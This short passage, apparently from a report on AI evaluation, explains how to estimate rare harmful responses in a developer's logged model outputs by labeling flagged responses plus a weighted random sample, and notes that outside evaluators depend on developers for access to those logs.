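Harmful responses may also be rare. If one logged response in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 100. People could label every response that any reading flags, plus a random sample of the rest, and weight the results to estimate how many harmful responses all the readings missed. Developers hold the logs, so outside evaluators would need access to them or need to rely on the developer to run the comparison.
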